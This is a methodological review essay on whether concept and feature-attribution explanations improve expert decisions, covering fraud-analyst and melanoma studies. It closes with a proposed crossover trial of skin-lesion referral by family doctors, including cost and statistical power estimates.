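In the repeat study, the score improved accuracy by about 6 percentage points (p = 0.03) but hardly changed regret. With the score, analysts blocked fewer legitimate customers, but they still missed about half of the frauds, and missed frauds are the expensive mistakes.

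The score also saved 28 seconds per transaction. The times include ten minutes for every escalation, so about 22 of those seconds came from analysts escalating 2.2% of transactions instead of 5.9%. If analysts had only been able to approve or decline, the experiment would have missed most of this saving.

Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve any measure of correctness. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts about 16 and 14 seconds slower per transaction, or roughly 25 minutes per hundred transactions. Even so, analysts said they were sure of their decisions over 10 percentage points more often with explanations than with the score alone.

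The placebo results make this increase in confidence harder to defend. When analysts were given random or irrelevant explanations instead of real ones, they were less confident and rated the information they had much lower, but their decisions were about as good. Their ratings reflected how sensible an explanation looked and had no detectable connection with how much it helped. Buçinca and colleagues' participants likewise preferred the explanations that helped them less.

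### How much did realism change the answer?

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of the earlier experiment. This is true of the score, which reduced accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by 6 in the repeat. If the transactions are treated as independent, those effects differ by about three standard errors. The change for explanations is less certain. In 2021, accuracy was 9 points higher with TreeSHAP than with the score alone. In the repeat, accuracy was about the same in both conditions, but the effects in the two experiments differ by less than two standard errors.

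Some of the change could come from the fraud rate. Applying the 2021 error rates to a sample with 15% fraud gives an accuracy of about 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. The earlier finding that analysts do best without the model therefore depended on the artificial fraud rate. But the score would still have reduced accuracy, so the fraud rate can't explain the whole reversal. The analysts must have used the score differently, or the small 2021 sample was misleading. When all three analysts reviewed the same transactions in 2021, their agreement fell to chance level once they saw the score, which suggests that something unusual happened at that stage.

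Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change mattered. In both experiments, the analysts also worked with the data first, then the score, then the explanations, so practice may account for some of the time they saved with the score. Practice is less likely to explain why they slowed down when the explanations were added, although TreeSHAP was the first explanation they used and may have taken longer because it was new to them.

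The repeat experiment gives stronger evidence that explanations slow analysts down than that they are useless. Only about 75 transactions in each condition were fraudulent, so the experiment could reliably detect only a change of about 23 percentage points or more in the share of frauds caught. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score and between 38% and 41% with explanations. That drop could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that explanations helped analysts catch more.

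The experiment also did not fully match the analysts' real job. The transactions were historical, so no decision cost the retailer anything, and the analysts received no feedback, which they named in the interviews as an important difference from their normal work. The three were the only analysts available for this work, which makes them the right people to test, but the results may not apply to other fraud teams.

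### Would concepts have done better?

Feature attributions and concept explanations have different weaknesses. An attribution might show an analyst that the time since the card's last purchase raised the score. The analyst can already see that time on the screen but still has to work out why it is suspicious. A concept such as "suspicious delivery" supplies the interpretation. Attributions can also be repetitive. In the 2021 experiment, LIME used only 34 of the 111 available inputs, and one input appeared in about 90% of its explanations.

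Concepts may have another advantage in this job because users can correct them. A correction is more likely to change the label when the score is close to the threshold, as it is for most transactions that reach an analyst. A test on randomly chosen transactions could therefore understate the value of corrections.

Concept explanations are likely to slow people down as well, because people have to read the concepts, and correcting them takes even longer. They could also raise confidence without improving decisions, since concepts are meant to resemble an expert's own reasons. The same methods can certainly be used to study concept models. Researchers could test one with the real fraud rate, a third button and a set of random concepts as a placebo.

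The analysts wanted explanations that showed how the highlighted inputs related to past decisions, and an interface that directed them to the relevant information. A concept display could direct them there by linking "suspicious delivery" to the delivery details, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Concepts for fraud analysts

Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) had already built a concept model for this kind of work, described in *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*. The model, JOEL, is a neural network that first predicts concepts such as "suspicious email" and "good customer history", then uses this concept layer to predict fraud. Fraud analysts helped choose the concepts so that the explanations would resemble their own reasoning.

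The dataset's 9.3 million transactions had no concept labels, so the researchers matched rules from an older fraud system to concepts, making about 300 links. For example, if a customer had tried several cards in a week, the transaction received the labels "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". Three in-house fraud experts then labelled 1,561 transactions by hand, choosing a decision and the concepts behind it.

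Balayan and colleagues measured the model's concept predictions by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher value to a transaction that has the concept than to one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was 0.84 on labels derived from the rules, but only 0.54 on the experts' labels. The model had learned to reproduce the rules, but it did little better than guessing at predicting the experts' labels.

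Further training on 1,000 of the experts' transactions raised the average AUC to 0.61 on the other 561. It rose from 0.29 to 0.71 for "suspicious items" but fell from 0.43 to 0.33 for "good customer history". After training, predictions for the three concepts that would reassure an analyst ("good customer history", "all details match" and "nothing suspicious") were all worse than guessing. An analyst who relied on them would have been more likely to let fraud through.

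In this research, the experts taught the model. Balayan and colleagues measured the experts' accuracy, which was between 60% and 64%, before showing them any explanations, and left the effect of explanations on their decisions to future work. The results give some indication of how hard it is to teach a model a profession's concepts, but they don't show whether fraud analysts make better decisions with concept explanations.

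### Melanoma in dermatologists' own words

Dermatology has larger studies of how professionals use concepts, although concept explanations are still a minority there. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found that 8 of about 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer used text explanations in terms familiar to dermatologists.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 3,611 images that 14 dermatologists had annotated with characteristics such as "grey patterns" and "polymorphous vessels". The model diagnosed melanoma if it detected at least two melanoma characteristics, so a doctor could see how it had reached its answer. It showed each characteristic in words and outlined the relevant part of the image.

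The study was completed by 116 clinicians: 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and one specialist nurse. They diagnosed the same 15 images three times, first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. At least two weeks passed between phases. Seven of the images were melanomas, seven were ordinary moles and one was a repeat.

The clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the model's diagnosis. It was 73.2% when they also saw explanations, not a significant further improvement (p = 0.34). On average, the clinicians still did worse than the model, which scored 81% in testing.

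Explanations significantly increased confidence and trust, but by less than the reported percentages suggest. Chanda and colleagues report increases of 12% in confidence and 18% in trust. Going by the average ratings they give elsewhere, both rose by only about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, or roughly 3.5%. The 12% and 18% are probably averages of the percentage change for each image. This method exaggerates increases, because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100% and a fall from 4 to 2 as only −50%.

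More trust in a model is useful only when its predictions are correct. Clinicians agreed with the model's wrong diagnoses 63% of the time without explanations and 68% with them. This increase was not significant, but there is no sign that the explanations helped clinicians catch mistakes.

Using the profession's vocabulary also didn't guarantee that clinicians would agree with the explanations. When two clinicians explained their diagnoses of the same image, the overlap between the characteristics they chose averaged 0.28, on a scale where 1 means identical choices. The average overlap between clinicians and the model was 0.27. For ordinary moles, the model's most common explanation was "melanoma simulator", a term that one annotator had used for most of them. That annotator's habit therefore affected what all 116 clinicians saw, and many of them disagreed with the term.

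### The eye-tracking study

In their 2025 eye-tracking study, Chanda and colleagues tested an improved model with 76 dermatologists. Each diagnosed 16 images with the model's diagnosis alone and then, at least two weeks later, diagnosed the same images with explanations as well. Webcams tracked most participants' eyes, while 25 took part on site with a dedicated eye-tracking device.

This time, explanations raised balanced accuracy significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). The gain equals less than half an extra correctly classified image per dermatologist. The on-site group improved by a similar amount, from 84.0% to 86.3%, but the group was too small for the difference to be significant.

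Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why this study found a benefit and the earlier one did not. The model was more accurate, it showed only its most confident explanation, and participants didn't have to rate their confidence and trust. These reasons are plausible, but the two results may not conflict, because the gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points differ by less than two standard errors.

The order of the phases is a more serious problem. In both studies, explanations always came last, when participants had already seen the same images. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors seldom recognise medical images they have seen before, but that evidence comes from radiology. A group that saw the images twice, both times with the diagnosis but no explanations, would have shown how much people improve on a second viewing.

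The new model was also no longer a strict concept bottleneck. The researchers gave it a separate output for the diagnosis so that they could train it on images without annotations. The characteristics shown on the screen therefore no longer determined the diagnosis. If the explanations helped, they did so without being its full basis.

Dermatologists looked harder when they had explanations. When they agreed with the model, their eyes stopped on an average of 14.2 points per image without explanations and 16.7 with them. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7. Some of the increase must come from having more on the screen to look at, but it fits with the fraud analysts taking longer when they had explanations.

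### Real dermatologists, artificial clinic

These are about the most realistic participants a study of melanoma can have, but the task left out much of their usual work. They judged images without meeting a patient. Half of the images showed melanomas, and every growth had been suspicious enough for a biopsy, while Chanda and colleagues note that most growths in a clinic are clearly benign. Participants could work at home and take up to two weeks, and their mistakes harmed nobody. As a reward, they were credited as collaborators on the paper, whether or not their diagnoses were right.

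The 2024 study let participants answer "melanoma", "nevus (leave in)" or "nevus (excise)", where a nevus is a mole. The scoring treated both nevus answers as the same, so it did not assess the decision that matters most to a patient, which is whether to remove the lesion. A dermatologist who thought a melanoma was probably a mole but wanted to remove it was counted as wrong, although in a clinic the laboratory would have found the cancer. The "nevus (excise)" option resembles the fraud analysts' third button, and scoring it separately could have shown whether explanations lead to fewer missed cancers or fewer unnecessary operations.

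Research in clinics hasn't yet filled this gap. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* compared an AI system with dermatologists at several centres in Germany, but it didn't test explanations or the system's effect on dermatologists' decisions.

### Which way does realism push the results?

| Study | People | Domain | Task | Session |
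|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues | Three professional fraud analysts | Real transactions, but half fraudulent | Approve or decline, scored by accuracy | 1,300 past transactions |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | The same three analysts | Real transactions at the real fraud rate | Approve, decline or escalate, scored by money lost | 3,500 past transactions, no feedback |
| Balayan and colleagues | Three in-house fraud experts | Real transactions and fraud concepts | Label transactions, with no test of help from concepts | 1,561 past transactions |
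| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists | Biopsied growths, half melanomas | Diagnose from one image and give ratings | 15 images, three times, online |
| Chanda and colleagues, eye-tracking | 76 dermatologists | Biopsied growths, half melanomas | Diagnose from one image | 16 images, twice, online or on site |

Only the two fraud experiments deliberately changed realism while keeping the people and the explanations the same. As conditions became more realistic, the apparent benefit of explanations disappeared, explanations began to slow people down, and the effect of the score reversed. In Buçinca and colleagues' nutrition experiments, people's preference between explanations also reversed when a real decision replaced a proxy task. The second melanoma study found a larger benefit than the first, but this followed changes mainly to the model and its display,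 and the images were no closer to clinical practice.

Greater realism has therefore tended to shrink or reverse effects, but only two comparisons support this. One had three participants and the other used crowdworkers and a simulated AI. Neither tested a concept bottleneck model, so there is no direct evidence of how realism affects the benefit of concept interventions.

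## When is an artificial study enough, and how can a realistic one be made affordable?

Amarasinghe and colleagues needed three professional analysts and 3,500 past transactions to test explanations at a single retailer. Researchers can't repeat that effort for every new way of explaining a model, and some questions can be answered without it.

### What an artificial experiment can establish

The psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). Critics had complained that psychologists' samples and settings were too unlike real life for their results to generalise. Mook replied that researchers often don't intend to generalise their results to real life. They may want to know whether something can happen at all, even if it rarely does, or they may be testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory.

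Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, illustrates the point about theories with a freeway that is wet either because it rained or because somebody washed it. A wet street in the next town resembles the freeway more than a wet leaf at the top of a ten-metre tree does. But the leaf is better evidence of rain, because someone may have washed the street too, while hardly anyone would wash a treetop. Evidence that closely resembles what we want to explain tends to fit all the competing theories, so we can't use it to choose between them.

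The same reasoning applies to concept explanations. They might help because people compare each concept with the picture and find the model's mistakes, or because any list of words makes people slow down and look again. A realistic trial in a clinic could show that decisions improved, but not which of these was the reason. An experiment can separate the two by showing people random concepts, like the placebo explanations that the fraud analysts saw, even though no hospital would install such a system.

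One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and an artificial study can supply it, as Buçinca and colleagues' nutrition experiments did.

Most studies of concept explanations instead aim to find out whether concepts improve decisions. They follow what Chow, drawing on Mook, calls the agricultural model. A researcher tests on a field whether a fertiliser raises yields, and farmers act on the result, so it matters whether the soil and seeds in the test resemble their own. The same applies to a study meant to help a hospital decide whether to show concepts to its doctors, and Mook's defence doesn't cover it. *Promises and Perils of Experimentation* similarly argues that external validity matters for experiments that advise policymakers but isn't required for those that test theories.

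*Promises and Perils of Experimentation* also describes a danger for researchers who only test theories. The effects they find in experiments shape their theories, and those theories shape the next experiments, until the two fit only each other. Research on concept models runs this risk when developers refine a method on bird photographs and then test it with people on more bird photographs.

Proof that an effect can happen also doesn't show how large it will be elsewhere. *Unjustified generalization* gives an example from research on stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when reminded of a negative stereotype about their group. The effect appears to shrink as studies more closely resemble high-stakes testing.

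### Two claims about concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised a smaller share of the concepts in a longer list. This is useful even though the participants were crowdworkers, because doctors also get tired and have a limited reading speed. A designer should therefore expect long lists to cause trouble in a clinic. The exact limit probably differs for doctors, since a dermatologist may take in several familiar signs at a glance, while a doctor with a full waiting room may not get through ten.

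Whether clinicians will decide better with concepts depends on how accurate they already are, whether they can check the concepts, and how ready they are to give up their own diagnosis. Crowdworkers can't stand in for them on any of these. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, calls it unclear whether results from crowdworkers would generalise to judges or doctors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI, and 20 of them still used lay users or crowdworkers.

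### If it fails with lay people, will it fail with experts?

Lay people have the most to gain from a model's help, so it may seem reasonable to test an explanation on them first and involve experts only if it helps them.

This reasoning is sound when the cause of the failure would affect experts too. If a display takes two minutes to read or people can't find the slider, dermatologists will have the same trouble. The reasoning is wrong when lay people fail because they don't know enough to use the explanation. In an invented example, a skin model is right 80% of the time. Lay people overrule 30% of its mistakes with or without concepts, because they can't tell whether a patch shows "plaque". Dermatologists accept 95% of its correct labels either way, but overrule 50% of its mistakes without concepts and 70% with them, so their accuracy rises from 86% to 90%. A developer who tested only lay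 people would abandon a display that removed more than a quarter of the dermatologists' errors.

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) shows how an average can hide a benefit. People recruited on Prolific made medical decisions about imaginary aliens, with advice on how much each of an alien's measurements mattered. This advice was a feature attribution, not a concept explanation. The researchers had first used a computer simulation to predict 17 differences between kinds of advice. Only 7 appeared among participants as a whole, but 13 appeared among the better-scoring half.

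The participants' written strategies suggest why. Fifteen of the 156 said they had no strategy, and others ignored the advice and tried to work out rules from ten examples. In one task, people had to say whether an alien doctor had used a forbidden measurement. They could tell by checking whether the advice gave that measurement a weight of zero. Four people didn't know how to read the advice and checked whether the measurement had the smallest weight instead.

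The 13 out of 17 result needs some caution because each group had about ten people, so the better half was about five. The researchers selected those people by their scores, which makes each group look more uniform, and the differences look more certain, than they were. Learning quickly about aliens also doesn't make someone a domain expert. The experiment is an existence proof in Mook's sense. It shows that an explanation can fail on average and still help people who know how to use it, but it doesn't show how often dermatologists would succeed where lay people fail.

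If an explanation doesn't help lay participants, researchers could test whether missing knowledge is the reason by telling some of them the true value of each concept. If the model's concepts then help these participants catch its mistakes, they lacked knowledge, and the explanation is worth testing with experts. If the concepts still don't help, the explanation is less likely to help experts.

### Testing in stages

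In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe their Carnegie Mellon University group's workflow for testing whether explanations are useful to people in their intended applications. Researchers first define a concrete use, if necessary with people who work in the field. They then choose explanation methods and compare them with baselines that don't involve explanations. This evaluation can run in stages, from cheap tests that narrow down the choice of methods to a study with real users.

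The stages are Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation plus a new one, in which a computer program replaces the person but does the real task with the real data. The new stage addresses a problem with the usual cheap tests, which is that they measure something convenient, such as the length of an explanation, that may be unrelated to the intended use.

Chen and Talwalkar describe two applications. In the repeat of the fraud experiment, which they both worked on, the researchers had real transactions and real analysts, so they went straight to the last stage. They found this hard to organise because the analysts had to take time from their regular work. The other application, to peer review, started with a cheaper stage but has not reached the last one. Neither shows a method passing through all the stages and then succeeding with its intended users.

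A filter can also discard good methods. If each of three cheap stages passes 80% of useful methods, only about half (0.8³ = 51%) will reach the experts. The stages save money only if their results tend to agree with the experts', and the nutrition experiments show that they can disagree. Cheap stages are safest for finding outright faults, such as a model whose label hardly changes when a user corrects its concepts.

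### Asking an expert to design the stand-in

The peer-review project dealt with people who assign submitted papers to conference reviewers. A model gives them a shortlist of scored candidates, and they choose the best match, usually in a hurry. Chen, Talwalkar and their collaborators worked with Nihar Shah, an expert in peer review, to design a simpler task with the same structure. Participants read a summary and picked the matching article from several candidates. The articles overlapped, so the right choice could depend on one detail, such as a mention of rising river levels.

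Most people who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights helped, but as a group they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score. The team also tried its own method, which highlighted passages in the candidate documents that were similar to the summary and didn't explain the model. People who saw these highlights did better than both other groups.

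With an expert's help, a proxy task is more likely to keep the difficult part of the job, which here was noticing the one detail that separates similar documents. For skin lesions, a dermatologist might insist on including cases where every warning sign is present but the growth is harmless. But the expert's approval is not evidence that the results carry over to the real job. In the proxy task, each summary had one correct article, while two conference organisers could reasonably disagree about the best reviewer. Chen and Talwalkar say the team plans to test its method in more realistic peer-review settings.

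### Simulated users

The program that replaces a person in the new stage is called a SimEval. Researchers give a machine-learning model the same information a participant would see, including the explanation, and train it to give the right answer. In the fraud case, the model would receive the transaction, the score and the explanation, and learn to predict whether the transaction was fraudulent. If it does no better with the explanation than without, the explanation probably adds little useful information. When Chen and Talwalkar's group tried this with the fraud company, the results matched the analysts' lack of improvement.

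This test suits some explanations better than others. A concept bottleneck model calculates its concepts from the photograph, so an ideal observer of the photograph would learn nothing from them. Concepts help people by pointing out what they overlooked, so a program that never overlooks anything can't be used to measure this benefit.

XAIsim2real, the simulation that produced Nofshin and colleagues' 17 predictions, gives its simulated users some human limitations. Instead of comparing named explanation methods, it compares properties that an explanation might have. An explanation here is a list of weights, w, one for each measurement in x. Multiplying each measurement by its weight and adding the results, written x·w, gives an approximation of the model's output, f(x). The simulation measures three properties:

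- Faithfulness is high when the average of (f(x′) − x′·w)² is small for cases x′ close to x, so that the weights reproduce what the model does nearby.
- Robustness is high when the largest value of |w − w′| / |x − x′| for similar cases is small, so that similar cases get similar explanations.
- Sparsity is high when few of the weights differ from zero.

For each property, the researchers find the most faithful explanation that has it. They then train a simulated user on ten solved examples. This user is a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) limited to two levels, because people are unlikely to work out anything more complicated in one sitting. The numbers it receives are rounded to one significant figure. A second version imitates people with little time or patience by using only the two largest weights when it adds up the effects of the measurements.

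Different tasks required explanations with different properties. Detecting whether a model had used a forbidden measurement required faithful explanations, since a small weight could be the only clue. Predicting how the output would respond to a change in one measurement required robust ones. For example, a risk score might rise with pulse rate overall but fall slightly over a few short ranges. Within those ranges, a faithful explanation indicates that a higher pulse lowers the risk, which is true for a tiny change but wrong for a large one. A robust explanation leaves out the small dips and shows the upward trend.

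To validate the simulation, Nofshin and colleagues tested four of its 18 set-ups, covering three tasks and adding time pressure to one of them. They recruited 287 people, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks. No significant difference went in the opposite direction to the simulation's prediction, which is encouraging. But the power formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 1.25 standard deviations for two groups of ten, so the experiment would have missed most reversals. None of the five predictions about time pressure, the condition closest to a busy clinic, held for participants as a whole. The researchers had also chosen many of the test questions because the simulated user did well on them with the favoured explanation and badly with the others, so differences on ordinary questions would probably be smaller.

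The choice of aliens as the subject is the main limitation for use with experts. Nofshin and colleagues wanted a subject nobody knew anything about, whereas experts have prior knowledge of theirs. They suggest that a simulated user could start with some knowledge of the subject, but they didn't test one. Until somebody does, researchers can use XAIsim2real to choose which displays to try first, but not to predict what an expert such as a dermatologist will do.

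### Choosing criteria to suit the use

When even a small study with experts is too expensive, developers may have to judge an explanation by its properties alone. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues tried to find out which properties matter for which use. They collected 12 criteria from earlier research and six reasons for wanting an explanation, such as improving a model, auditing it or making a decision with its help. They asked 35 researchers and data scientists with expertise in explainable AI and 32 crowdworkers who owned investments to rate each criterion's importance from 1 to 5. The crowdworkers considered only an investment adviser and skipped the questions about improving models.

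For decision support, the highest combined ratings were for showing how certain the model is (4.31), stating the explanation's own limits (4.24) and being faithful to the model (4.22). Compactness was rated lowest, at 3.09. For auditing, faithfulness was clearly rated highest, at 4.66. The explainability experts rated interactivity highest for decision support, at 4.29, while the crowdworkers gave it 3.81.

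Liao and colleagues suggest scoring an explanation method on each criterion and weighting the scores by these ratings, so that each use has its own ranking of methods. But the weights are too similar to make much difference. If the decision-support ratings are divided by their total, the most important criterion gets 9.5% of the weight and the least important gets 6.8%, so a method that did well on a plain average would nearly always do well on the weighted one.

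The ratings are also opinions about imagined situations, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. Nofshin and colleagues likewise criticize the survey for measuring how helpful people expected an explanation to be, not how much it improved their performance. The experts' ratings didn't differ significantly between five applications, including medical diagnosis. But only about seven people rated each application, and they were experts in explanations, not medicine.

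The survey is more useful as a checklist. Developers of concept models rarely warn users when a set of concepts does not settle the diagnosis, which was the case for 306 of the images that Nápoles and colleagues examined. Both groups of respondents thought this kind of openness was important, and a developer could add such a warning before recruiting any clinicians.

### Houses in place of kidneys

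Another way to save experts' time is to run most of the experiments in a different field and move to medicine at the end. Missouri S&T's *Translating Human Subjects Research Across Domains* describes such a plan for an AI system that would help surgeons and transplant coordinators decide whether to accept a donor kidney. Harishankar Subramanian and Casey Canfield, who work on the project, chose real estate for the early experiments.

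They looked for a field in which ordinary people have knowledge to add to the AI's, so that they wouldn't simply accept its predictions. The information had to come in tables, like a donor's age and blood results, and outcomes had to be reasonably predictable, which ruled out fantasy football and sports betting. They also wanted decisions that experts could disagree on. The kidney system learns from surgeons' past decisions, because nobody can know how a patient would have done with a kidney the surgeon turned down. Buying a house meets these conditions, and it also involves matching a buyer with an available house.

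Designs that work with houses would go on to a field trial in kidney transplantation. The project's page describing these plans reports no results from either stage, so there is no evidence yet that a display that works for house buyers also works for surgeons. Bogani and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt it, since nearly the same experimental design produced different results for emails and sparrows.

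Choosing a substitute field for its structure is still better than using whatever dataset is available. For a skin-diagnosis model, mushroom foraging might be a better substitute than birdwatching, because foragers judge visible features that are sometimes ambiguous, deadly species are rare, and missing one is far worse than throwing away a good mushroom.

### A study of skin-lesion referral

All these methods postpone the study with experts, and none replaces it. Such a study could, for example, test a concept bottleneck model for family doctors who photograph suspicious growths through a dermatoscope. The model would predict seven concepts, such as irregular streaks and a blue-whitish veil, and use them to recommend whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist. A group of medical practices would want to know whether the concepts are worth having.

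*People.* The participants are 40 family doctors who already use a dermatoscope, since they are the intended users.

The images come from 2,500 consecutive patients in old records, not selected for difficulty or clear features. We assume that 5% of these patients (125) turned out to have melanoma. The records should be old enough to show what happened to growths that nobody removed. The doctors also see each patient's age, the position of the growth and whether the patient had noticed a change, because they would know these things in practice and the model doesn't receive them.

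*Task.* The doctor can refer the patient, reassure them or ask to see them again in three months.

Each doctor works under four conditions: alone, with the model's recommendation, with the recommendation and fixed concepts, and with concepts they can change. Any decision study needs the first two as baselines.

In this crossover design, every doctor works in every condition, so differences in skill largely cancel out. Ten doctors follow each of these orders:

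| First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Recommendation | Changeable concepts | Fixed concepts |
| Recommendation | Fixed concepts | Alone | Changeable concepts |
| Fixed concepts | Changeable concepts | Recommendation | Alone |
| Changeable concepts | Alone | Fixed concepts | Recommendation |

Each condition appears once in every quarter and immediately follows each of the others exactly once, so practice doesn't favour any of them. Each doctor judges 500 of the images and never sees any image twice. Eight doctors judge each image, two in each condition.

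The doctors judge 25 cases per session, with two sessions a week for ten weeks. This gives five sessions in each condition, enough to see whether the doctors stop looking at the concepts once they are no longer new. A typical session contains one melanoma or none. A week after each session, the software shows each doctor the laboratory results only for the growths they referred, which imitates the selective feedback that doctors get at work.

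*Outcome.* The main measure is the total harm per 1,000 patients. A missed melanoma counts most, a delayed diagnosis less and an unnecessary referral least. Doctors and patients agree on these weights before the study starts. The researchers record the time per case and report each kind of mistake separately, since other practices may weigh them differently.

In the pilot, 30 crowdworkers try the interface before any doctor takes part. This tests whether people can find the controls, understand the three buttons and notice when the recommendation changes. If a problem affects one user in ten, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 will run into it. The researchers don't compare the crowdworkers' accuracy between conditions, because they would learn little about doctors from it.

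### What it would cost

The estimate below assumes that a case takes one minute on average.

| Work | Basis | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Judging cases | 40 doctors, 500 cases each | 333 |
| Training and a final interview | 40 doctors, 1 hour 40 minutes each | 67 |
| Checking the model's concepts | 2 dermatologists, 500 images each | 17 |
| Advice on the design | A dermatologist and a family doctor, 4 hours each | 8 |
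| Total | | 425 |

At an assumed £100 an hour, this comes to £42,500, about 30 times what Bogani and colleagues paid participants across their two experiments. That figure excludes the researchers' salaries and the cost of assembling the records.

Most of the expense comes from the realistic share of melanomas. Each condition produces 5,000 judgements, but only 250 of them concern a melanoma. If doctors with the recommendation alone refer 80% of melanomas, and we treat the judgements as independent, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of

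√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 250) = 3.6 percentage points

Multiplying this by 2.8 gives a smallest detectable difference of 10 points. It rises to about 11 if the benefit of concepts varies between doctors and between images with a standard deviation of 10 points. If half the images showed melanomas, the study could collect the same 250 judgements per condition in 33 hours of reading instead of 333. This helps explain why researchers so often use balanced sets. The practices could save money by running a balanced study first and paying for the realistic one only if the result was promising. However, doctors who see a melanoma in half the pictures may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

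### What it still could not show

Even with 425 hours of experts' time, the study might not detect a worthwhile benefit. If concepts led doctors to refer 83% of melanomas instead of 80%, detecting the difference would take about 11 times as many judgements, or 3,700 hours of reading. It would be even harder to detect whether concepts help doctors catch the model's mistakes. If the model missed 25 of the 125 melanomas, each condition would include only 50 judgements of those 25, and the smallest detectable difference would be about 28 percentage points.

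In the crossover, doctors can also apply what they learned from the concepts to cases they later judge alone, which would make the concepts look less useful than they are. Only the first quarter avoids this problem, and it has only ten doctors per condition.

The patients in the study were treated long ago, so the doctors can't question or examine them and aren't responsible for the outcome. Doctors who volunteer for ten weeks of extra work may be more interested in AI or skin disease than their colleagues. Finding out whether the concepts lead to earlier treatment would take a trial in routine care, with some practices using the full display and others only the recommendation, and enough patients to include several hundred melanomas.
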